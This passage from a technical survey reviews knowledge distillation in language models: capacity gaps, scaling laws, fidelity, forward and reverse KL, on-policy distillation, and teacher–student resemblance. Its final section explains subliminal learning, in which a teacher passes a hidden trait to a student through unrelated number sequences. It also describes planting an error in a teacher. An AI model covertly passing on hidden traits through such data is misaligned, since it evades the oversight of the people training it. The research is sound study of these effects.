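The teacher's accuracy on the data it labels also matters. Goel and colleagues drew the examples for training the teacher, training the student and testing from the same datasets. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data differ, ordinary training often leaves the student worse than its teachers. Their method learns how much weight to give each of several teachers while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and outperformed other methods by over 30 percent on the unfamiliar data.

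## When does a stronger teacher fail to produce a better student?

In distillation on soft labels, a stronger teacher usually produces a better student, but only up to a point. After that, further improvement adds little and can even make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap because it tends to appear when the teacher can learn much more than the student.

### What soft labels add

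Suppose a language model has to continue "She poured the tea into a" with one of three possible words. The training text continues with "mug".

| | cup | mug | hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hard label from the text | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's soft label | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Push from the hard label | −0.40 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.35 |

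The push, which is the target minus the student's probability for a word, determines how strongly a training step raises or lowers that word's raw score. The hard label lowers "cup" as much as "hat", although "cup" is a sensible answer. Hard labels would eventually correct this because other training texts will contain "cup", but the soft label corrects it with one example.

Giving the teacher's loss a weight of $\alpha$ and the true text a weight of $1-\alpha$ amounts to training on a single mixed target:

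$$\alpha\,p_T + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

Here $y$ is the hard label. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.30 for "cup", 0.675 for "mug" and 0.025 for "hat". The weight $\alpha$ matters most when the teacher is poor. If a bad teacher gave "hat" a probability of 0.7 and "mug" 0.1, a student with $\alpha = 1$ would learn to write "hat". With $\alpha = 0.2$, the target would be 0.82 for "mug" and 0.14 for "hat".

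### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu trained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then used each of the 24 teachers to train a new 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. They tried six mixing weights between 0.2 and 1 for each teacher and reported the best result for each type of test. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over 15 multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

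| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7-billion teacher | 1.7-billion teacher | 3.8-billion teacher | 8.0-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

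Most teachers helped, including the one with the same size and token budget as the student. But among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the gain fell from 4.3 to 3.5 to 2.8 percent as the teacher grew from 1.7 to 3.8 to 8.0 billion parameters. The largest teacher helped most when trained on only 30 billion tokens.

With weak teachers, the mixture needed plenty of true text. With the weakest teacher, the student's perplexity on text like its training data was 2.9 percent worse at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 68.7 percent worse at $\alpha = 1$. With the strongest teacher, perplexity improved by about 4 percent at both 0.8 and 1.

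But the differences in accuracy are small. The student without a teacher averaged 40.1 percent, so the gains of 4.3, 3.5 and 2.8 percent are only about 1.6, 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Two 3.8-billion-parameter models that Lu and Liu trained on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds scored 42.9 and 42.2 percent. That 0.7-point difference is as large as the decline from 1.6 to 0.9. All the distilled students had the same seed and data order, which may reduce the random variation between them but can't remove it.

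Picking the best of six mixing weights on the test benchmarks also favours lucky results. When the researchers chose one weight per teacher for all the tests, the three gains were 3.2, 2.8 and 2.8 percent.

Most of the decline comes from one benchmark, ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. The student without a teacher scored 32.9 percent on it, which is about chance. With the three teachers, its score changed by +9.1, −0.9 and −7.9 percent. Without ANLI, the average gains would be about 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 percent. On HellaSwag, where the student scored twice chance, the gain rose with the size of the teacher, from 2.9 to 3.8 to 4.9 percent. On a set of easy science questions, the gains were 3.1, 4.6 and 0.9 percent.

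The evidence for some weak teachers has the same problem. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised its student's average accuracy by 1.3 percent, but the student's perplexity was 1.2 percent worse on text like the training data and 0.5 percent worse on other text. The student also scored 3.8 percent lower on HellaSwag. Its largest gain was 9.1 percent on a commonsense test, where its score rose from 18.9 to 20.6 percent, but guessing would score 20 percent. The same teacher trained on 50 billion tokens gives better evidence, because it improved perplexity on text unlike the training data by 1.6 percent, mostly on code and mathematics.

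The gains level off more clearly in perplexity, which is less noisy than these accuracy scores. Between 100 and 300 billion training tokens, the largest teacher's perplexity fell from 8.1 to 6.8, while its student's improvement over ordinary training fell from 4.2 to 4.0 percent on familiar text and from 8.9 to 7.2 percent on other text. The much stronger teacher therefore did not produce a better student, and it is uncertain whether it produced a worse one on the benchmarks.

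### Why a better teacher can be harder to learn from

The capacity gap was known well before these experiments. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) traces it to image recognition. Cho and Hariharan found in 2019 that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the gap. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues passed knowledge through models of intermediate size, much as Burns and colleagues later did in chess with weak teachers. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed using experiments on small models, which need little compute, to predict the best teacher size from the student's size, and found a roughly linear relationship between the two.

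Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple regression model. Suppose the truth is the sum of four independent features, each with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. The student can use only the first two features. As a stand-in for limited capacity, the squares of each model's coefficients can't add up to more than 1. The teacher learns from the truth, and the student learns from the teacher:

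| Features the teacher can use | Teacher's coefficient on each | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

A teacher with more features spreads its limited coefficients across more of them. Its own error falls, but the two features the student can use have less weight in its labels, and the student copies those smaller weights. The best teacher for this student has exactly the same features as the student.

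The result depends on the limit staying fixed as the teacher grows. Larger networks normally have more capacity overall, so the model illustrates one possible cause but doesn't show that it occurs in language models. The researchers also tested small neural networks on a task that mixed easy and hard examples. As they widened the teacher, the student first improved and then got worse. The same thing happened when they kept a wide teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, so the gap doesn't depend on size alone.

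### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. To find one for distillation, Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only to match soft labels, not to predict the true text.

In the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student has more parameters and trains on more tokens. It grows as the teacher improves, at a rate that depends on the teacher's loss relative to the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

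The capacity gap appears when the penalty rises faster than the teacher's loss falls. In an invented example with three teachers, the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 to 2.0, while the penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.45. The student's loss is the sum of the two, which gives 2.50, 2.40 and 2.45, so the middle teacher is best. A larger student, or one with more training text, would have a smaller penalty and could benefit from a stronger teacher.

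The fitted formula predicted students' losses to within about 1 percent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But because all its coefficients are positive, the penalty can't fall below zero, so the formula can't reproduce the runs, from the same experiments, in which a student outperformed its teacher.

According to the law, the teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore be interchangeable, even if one is small and trained for a long time while the other is large and trained briefly. This also explains the linear rule from 2023, which Busbridge and colleagues treat as a special case for teachers whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion.

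Lu and Liu found the same pattern only on text like the training data, and most clearly when the teacher's labels had a high weight. On other text, teachers with the same loss did not produce equally good students, and small teachers with long training often produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss. This is compatible with the scaling law, which predicts loss on the kind of text the models trained on. Someone who wants a student that works well on other text can't choose the teacher by its loss alone.

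### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if two conditions hold. The student's compute or training text must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist, or have other uses that justify training it. If developers have to train a teacher for just one student, they get a better student by using all the compute for ordinary training.

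With unlimited text, ordinary training finds the best model that the student's size allows. Distillation can match this only with an ideally chosen teacher. It has an advantage when text or compute is limited, because soft labels give the student more information per token.

Producing the teacher's labels also takes compute. As a rough rule, training a model on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it, and both amounts are proportional to the model's size. Labelling text with an 8-billion-parameter teacher therefore takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on it.

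Lu and Liu gave the distilled student and the comparison student equal amounts of text but didn't count the teacher's compute. Their results allow a rough comparison that includes it. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without distillation on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, which took 60 percent more compute. Its perplexity on familiar text was 11.5, compared with 11.65 for the best distilled student, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Distilling from the 8-billion-parameter teacher takes about 160 percent more compute than ordinary training on 50 billion tokens, even if the teacher has already been trained. For a developer with text to spare, more ordinary training would have been the better choice, although a few distilled students did slightly better on unfamiliar text.

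Distillation's advantage on familiar text also shrank when the student had more training. When the teacher and student were each trained on 300 billion tokens, distillation changed perplexity by between −0.8 and +0.9 percent, although the researchers tried only one mixing weight. Accuracy still improved by more than 3 percent with the two larger teachers.

### Must a good student copy its teacher?

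In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how a student's accuracy relates to its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces its teacher's predictions. Their teacher and student were image classifiers with the same design, trained on small photographs in 100 classes. As they gave the student more artificial images with the teacher's soft labels, it agreed with the teacher more often on new images but became less accurate. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, and copying the teacher more closely removed that advantage.

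When the teacher was instead an ensemble of three such networks, closer copying slightly improved the student. The ensemble was much more accurate than a single network, so the student had more to gain from matching it. But the student that copied the ensemble most closely was not always the most accurate.

Fidelity was low throughout. The best method produced 86 percent agreement between a student and its teacher, an ensemble of five networks. As a control, the researchers trained other students on an independent teacher's labels, and these students often agreed with the original ensemble nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from all the models being right, which chance-corrected measures are meant to account for.

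Stanton and colleagues traced the low fidelity to the training process. A lack of capacity can't explain it, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle match it exactly. In one test with a smaller network, such a student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100 percent when the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5 percent of the mixture used as the student's starting weights. When the student started further from the teacher, training settled on a different solution. Starting the student from the teacher's original random weights made no difference.

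*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared students with their teachers on individual examples. In most of the more than 20 settings tested, students exaggerated their teacher's confidence. On image tasks, students were typically even less confident than the teacher where the teacher was unsure. On most language tasks, they were more confident than the teacher where it was already confident. This happened even when student and teacher had the same design.

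Their explanation is that distillation strengthens gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In a linear model, the share of a pattern that training has learned after time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the pattern's strength. The student learns from a teacher that has itself learned only part of each pattern, so the two shares multiply:

$$\text{student's share} = (1-e^{-\lambda t_S})(1-e^{-\lambda t_T})$$

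Suppose a strong pattern has $\lambda = 1$, a weak one has $\lambda = 0.1$, and both models train for a time of 3. The teacher learns 95 percent of the strong pattern and 26 percent of the weak one. The student learns 90 percent and 7 percent. If the teacher had stopped when it had learned 90 percent of the strong pattern, it would still have learned 21 percent of the weak one.

The student therefore improves if the weak patterns are mostly noise, and gets worse if they contain information it needs. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that arbitrary departures from the teacher would still be harmful. They proved the effect only for linear regression, but also observed it in small neural networks.

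Later studies disagree about how well fidelity predicts a student's performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and improvement when students with the same design as their teachers trained on small datasets. This may be because a student with little data is far from its teacher's level and gains by moving towards it. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance. But it measured fidelity by how similar the models' written responses were, and a correct response can be similar to an incorrect one.

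### Which errors reach the student?

To find out where distillation helps and where it does harm, Lu and Liu sorted tokens by whether the true token was among the ten most probable for the teacher and for a student trained without a teacher:

| True token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the distilled student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | About 68% | About zero |
| Only the teacher | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
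| Only the student without a teacher | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither model | About 23% | About 10% better |

The student improved where only the teacher was right and got worse where only the student had been right, as Roth and colleagues found with image classifiers. A mixing weight below 1 limits this decline. The share of tokens that only the teacher predicted well was larger for stronger teachers, at 4.9 percent for the largest teacher and 2.3 percent for the smallest.

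A retrained copy of the student would probably show part of this pattern too, because the groups depend on the results of a single training run. Lu and Liu also found that distillation helps most on tokens that are hard to predict, and they take this as evidence that it transfers knowledge. This finding counts against label smoothing as the explanation, since label smoothing spreads a little probability evenly over all answers and helps most on easy tokens, but it doesn't rule out the uneven regularisation that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

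Students don't always inherit what their teachers have memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for training examples that the teacher had memorised but an ordinary student had not. Of 1,955 such examples, the distilled student had memorised only 18, or 0.9 percent. In machine translation, by contrast, Dankers and Raunak had found that students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. Those students trained on text the teacher had written, rather than on its probabilities.

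The choice of loss also affects which errors pass to the student. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in a teacher by fine-tuning it on some lists that stopped after the seventh item. It then compared forward KL, the usual KL divergence, with reverse KL, which swaps the two models in the formula. One teacher made the error in 2.25 percent of its samples. Its students made the error in about 1.5 percent of samples when trained with forward KL, and in none of 6,400 samples when trained with reverse KL.

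Forward KL weights each possible answer by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the error a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001. The push towards the error is 0.099 with forward KL but only about 0.005 with reverse KL, because the student hardly ever makes the error.

More frequent errors can have a larger effect. When the teacher made the error 48 percent of the time, students trained with forward KL made it in 76 percent of samples at one point in training and in 25 percent later. A student can therefore temporarily make an error more often than its teacher does, so its final error rate depends on when training stops.

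However, reverse KL also weakens the push towards a correct answer if the student almost never produces that answer, so it does not filter out errors specifically.

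## When must the student resemble the teacher to learn from it?

Reverse KL only weakly pushes the student towards answers it almost never produces. This matters most in on-policy distillation, where the student generates its own training text and reverse KL is the usual loss. In several experiments from 2026, students learned more from a teacher that resembled them than from a much stronger one.

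### How on-policy distillation works

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation gives it that practice. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. At each position in the response, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written so far.
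3. The training program compares these with the student's own probabilities at the same position.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the difference, and the updated student writes new responses.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence, added up over the response $y$ and averaged over prompts $x$ and responses:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

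Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. Many training programs save compute by looking only at the token the student actually wrote:

$$d_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose at some point in a solution the student gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If the student writes "so", the signal is log(0.8/0.6), or about +0.29, and training makes "so" more likely. If it writes "wait", the signal is log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69, and training makes "wait" less likely. The average signal is about −0.10, which is minus the reverse KL, so scoring only the token the student writes is correct on average. In tests by Li, Zuo and colleagues, this worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens at each position.

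This method gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole response. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use it.

The feedback doesn't depend on whether the response is correct. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared training on problems the teacher solved in all four attempts with training on problems it never solved. The students ended with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning more than its answers to particular problems.

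The teacher's feedback becomes less useful as responses get longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off the student's solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy advantage was 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens. It fell to 2 points when the teacher took over after 16,000 tokens, probably because the student's text was by then very different from anything the teacher would write.

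### The overlap ratio

To measure how closely the two models' token choices match, Li, Zuo and colleagues take the $k$ most probable next tokens for the student, $S_t$, and for the teacher, $T_t$, at each position. The overlap ratio is the share that appears in both sets, averaged over the student's responses:

$$\text{overlap ratio} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t \cap T_t|}{k}\right]$$

They normally use $k = 16$. If 12 of the student's top 16 tokens are also among the teacher's top 16, the ratio at that position is 0.75. Like raw agreement, the ratio isn't corrected for chance and doesn't account for which tokens lead to a correct answer. It also doesn't measure how each model divides probability among those tokens, so two models could have an overlap of 1 and still prefer different tokens.

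In successful runs, the overlap ratio rose from about 72 to 91 percent. In failed runs, it hardly changed. But the shared tokens already held 97 to 99 percent of both models' probability, so the tokens that joined the overlap must have been improbable. Most of the learning therefore changed the probabilities of tokens that were already plausible under both models. Training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on all of the student's top 16, and training on only the unshared tokens worked worse.

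Training directly causes part of the rise in overlap, as it does with other measures of agreement, so only the overlap at the start could help predict whether a run will succeed.

### Compatible reasoning and new ability

Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a student learns successfully from a teacher only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student hasn't already acquired in its own training.

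Researchers tested compatibility by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student that had only been pretrained, with each of two teachers that had broadly similar scores in competition mathematics. One teacher was Qwen3-4B, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions and reason. The researchers made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base. This second teacher had a higher initial overlap with the student and produced the better student. The overlap ratios later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained, which the researchers attribute to lasting harm from the early mismatch.

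However, the better teacher had already trained on the same roughly 17,000 problems that the students then trained on. In another of the paper's experiments, this teacher produced a better student with those problems than with problems it hadn't trained on. Its earlier training on these problems could therefore explain some of its advantage, although Li, Kong and colleagues found no substantial difference when they used other teachers' own training problems.

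Li, Zuo and colleagues tested whether new ability matters by comparing teachers before and after further reinforcement learning. One student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Its teachers were R1-Distill-7B, trained the same way, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same 7B model after further reinforcement learning. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models. In both families, the further-trained teacher helped the student much more than the original, which helped little.

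A better teacher might produce a larger gain simply because there is more to gain, so the researchers also calculated the share of the gap that the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovery rate} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

Unlike PGR, this measure starts from the student's own earlier score and treats the teacher's score as the target. It was also higher with the further-trained teachers.

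The researchers also reversed the roles, training JustRL-1.5B with R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it had been built from using reinforcement learning, as its teacher. JustRL-1.5B lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. Its score fell to the same level, along a nearly identical path, when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

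A higher-scoring teacher can therefore undo a student's progress. The researchers infer that the two teachers assigned almost the same probabilities to the student's text, and that the 7B model scored higher because it fit the same training data better. The matching scores are good evidence that the student returned to its earlier way of reasoning, but they don't prove the two teachers were interchangeable. The 7B model solves more problems on its own, so its probabilities must differ from the smaller model's somewhere.

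The term "new ability" may also be too strong. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The distilled student did clearly better with 64 attempts or fewer, but the untrained student caught up as the number grew. In Li and Liu's terms, distillation had elicited abilities the student already had. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured average accuracy over 16 attempts, so their results don't show whether the further-trained teachers gave the student new abilities or made its existing ones more reliable.

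### Do the 2026 studies agree?

Li, Kong and colleagues compared teachers that had the same origin as the student, meaning that both descended from the same base model, with teachers that did not. For the student R1-Distill-7B, they compared Polaris-7B, which has the same origin, with Light-R1-14B, which is more accurate but has a different origin. Light-R1-14B produced a much weaker student, which hardly improved on chains of linked problems. The overlap ratio started higher with same-origin teachers and rose during training, but it stayed flat or fell with other teachers.

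Same-origin teachers also affected students' performance in subjects outside the training problems. Students that trained only on mathematics moved close to such a teacher's level in programming. This effect can also make a student worse. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than R1-Distill-1.5B, and training R1-Distill-1.5B on JustRL-1.5B's feedback lowered its science score even when the training problems were mathematical.

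In one experiment, R1-Distill-7B learned mathematics from Light-R1-14B, and science and instruction-following from Polaris-7B. The student's mathematics scores fell as the researchers increased the share of mathematics problems. Polaris-7B is also strong in mathematics, and the student learned more mathematics from it through science and instruction-following problems than from Light-R1-14B through mathematics problems.

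Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, found an even larger contrast on 172 programming problems. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, initially scored 7.10 out of 100. One teacher was its "future self", a copy that reinforcement learning had improved to 14.65. The others were a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 30.42 and a larger model called Flash that scored 34.99. After ten updates, students trained with the future self averaged 13.55. Those trained with the two stronger teachers all scored between 3.07 and 3.71, about half their starting score.

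Before training, Ma had each teacher score the same 64 responses from the student. The future self's log probabilities on the student's reasoning averaged 0.021 below the student's, while each stronger teacher's averaged about 0.12 below. A teacher might help just by making the student more confident, so Ma ran a control in which the teacher was a frozen copy of the student at a lower temperature. The student in this control gained 1.77 points, about a quarter of the gain of the student taught by the future self with the same random seed.

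Ma noticed the link with closeness only after seeing the programming results, but then predicted the same ranking of teachers for a mathematics test. A 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 47.4 to 55.2 percent when taught by a later version of itself, and to 48.2 percent when taught by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. As in one of the experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues, the more effective teacher had already been trained on the problems used to teach the student.

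Wang and colleagues also report that their strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B with added reinforcement learning, gave the worst results, but it is safer to conclude only that a much stronger teacher brought no benefit. In their results table, the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged 28.1 percent over seven benchmarks with that teacher and 28.6 percent with a similarly trained 1.7B teacher. They describe the student trained with the strongest teacher as stuck near 2 percent on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, but the table gives 13.5 percent.

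The order changed when the student was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through post-training. Over four sets of competition problems, it averaged 34.4 percent with the 4B teacher and 33.4 percent with the 1.7B teacher, matching the 1.7B teacher's own score. The 4B teacher scored 54.0 percent, and its student closed only 57 percent of the gap.

| Study | Student | More effective teacher | Less effective teacher |
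|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zuo and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B (similar score) |
| Li, Zuo and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (slightly stronger) |
| Li, Kong and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | Light-R1-14B (stronger) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning (stronger) |
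| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning (slightly better results) | Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning (weaker) |
| Ma | Qwen3.5-9B | The student with reinforcement learning | Qwen3.8-27B and Flash (both stronger) |

A 4B teacher trained with reinforcement learning was the better choice in one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the worse choice in the other, probably because the two teachers started from different models. Li, Zuo and colleagues started from the 4B base model, which had been through the same kind of training as the student. Wang and colleagues started from the post-trained Qwen3-4B, so their teacher probably reasoned in a way that was less familiar to the student. Wang and colleagues' results with the post-trained student fit this explanation.

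A student can learn from a teacher that doesn't share its base model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B substantially helped R1-Distill-1.5B as its teacher, even though the two descend from different base models. However, both also descend from models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, which may have given them similar ways of reasoning.

Many of the best teachers were improved versions of their own students. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, so these teachers' gains were within their students' reach from the start. This makes it hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from resemblance. Ma notes that no one has tested a separately trained teacher that assigns equally high probabilities to the student's text.

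Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured the usefulness of feedback without training any students. At each point in a response, they had the student finish the text many times to estimate which next tokens led to correct answers. They then calculated how closely the change encouraged by the teacher's feedback matched the change that would most increase the chance of success. On yes-or-no reading questions, larger teachers gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student better guidance than the student gave itself when shown a solution, but this wasn't true for a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The best teacher can therefore depend on the student's size, although a better score on this measure doesn't guarantee that the student will perform better after training.

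The same study found almost no relationship between how useful the teacher's signal was at a given token and how far apart the two models' probabilities were there. The correlations were below 0.05, with the signal slightly more useful where the models differed more. Closeness at a token is therefore a poor sign that the teacher's signal there is good. This is consistent with Ma's result, which compares whole teachers.

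### Why unfamiliar tokens are hard to learn

A short formula shows why resemblance can matter. For reverse KL, the push on the raw score of token $j$ is

$$p_S(j)\left[\log\frac{p_T(j)}{p_S(j)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right]$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.2, the gradient of reverse KL on that token's logit has a size of 0.57. If the student gives it 0.0001, the gradient is about 0.001, or 500 times smaller, even though the models disagree more. With forward KL, the gradient would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The student's need to resemble the teacher therefore comes partly from the loss.

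In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) show how this can damage a student. Their student and teacher used different special tokens to end a response. The teacher gave the student's end token a very low probability, so training suppressed it. But the student almost never produced the teacher's end token, so it didn't learn to use that one instead. Its responses became long and repetitive. Giving both models the same end token, or leaving end tokens out of training, solved the problem.

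The overlap remained high while this happened. Once a text starts repeating, the teacher also tends to continue the repetition, so the two models agree on what comes next. High overlap during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the student is learning anything useful.

In the same study, Zhang, Liao and colleagues give another reason why R1-Distill-7B failed to teach R1-Distill-1.5B. They found that the student gave less probability to this teacher's preferred tokens than to those of JustRL-1.5B, the successful teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the teacher's lack of new ability. In their experiment, the 7B teacher started with the lower loss, which made it the closer teacher by that measure. Which teacher resembles the student more can therefore depend on the measure used.

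Choosing tokens by whether the student can learn from them also helps. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* scores each token by how much the student and teacher disagree and how learnable that disagreement is. Learnable disagreement was about twice as strongly related to the student's later movement towards the teacher as unlearnable disagreement. Training on only the highest-scoring 5 percent of tokens often matched or beat training on all of them.

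A student can still learn a lot from tokens where it disagrees strongly with the teacher. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher and student the same hints and measured how far their probabilities differed at each token. When they left out the 20% of tokens with the largest differences, the student made only about half of its usual gain in the first 100 steps. Leaving out a random 20% had little effect.

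Another remedy is to train the student on the teacher's text first. Li, Zuo and colleagues did this with 200,000 of Qwen3-4B's responses. The student began on-policy distillation with a much higher overlap and finished with better scores, though it had also had more training than the comparison student. But imitating a teacher's text doesn't always bring the student's text closer to what the teacher would write. When Ma trained a base model mainly on text from the 27B model and Flash, the base model's own reasoning became less probable under Flash than before.

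### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also resemble each other in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a teacher can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their main experiment. The teacher continues sequences of numbers after receiving a prompt that describes it as obsessed with cats, for example. The student trains on these numbers without seeing the prompt, and is then more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

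Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open Qwen model. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. They also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, to which they added a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify more than half of the test digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or a digit label. A student with different starting weights could not.

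Their explanation concerns a single small training step. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights when it learns the trait. For a given input, the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs, so the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's new outputs under squared error, its own weights change by

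$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\overline{J^\top J}\,\Delta_T$$

The bar is an average over the training inputs. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\overline{\|J\Delta_T\|^2} \;\ge\; 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step can't increase that loss. The trait can pass through numbers or random noise because the same weights also affect those outputs.

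An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Let its output on number sequences be $a + b$ and its preference for owls be $b$, with both weights starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $b$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student trained only to match that number output raises both weights to 0.5, so its preference for owls also rises to 0.5. But if the student's number output were $a - b$, matching the teacher would raise $a$ to 0.5 and lower $b$ to −0.5, making its preference for owls negative. Different starting weights can have a similar effect in a real network, because the same change in output then requires different changes in the weights.

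The argument guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. Real training also takes many steps, and the argument doesn't show that models with different starting weights can never pass on a trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they can. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared them with control students whose numbers came from a model without the preference. The table counts a run as a success if the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control. The increases are medians among the successful runs only:

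| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Typical increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 points |
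| OLMo | Starting weights, but not the training data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

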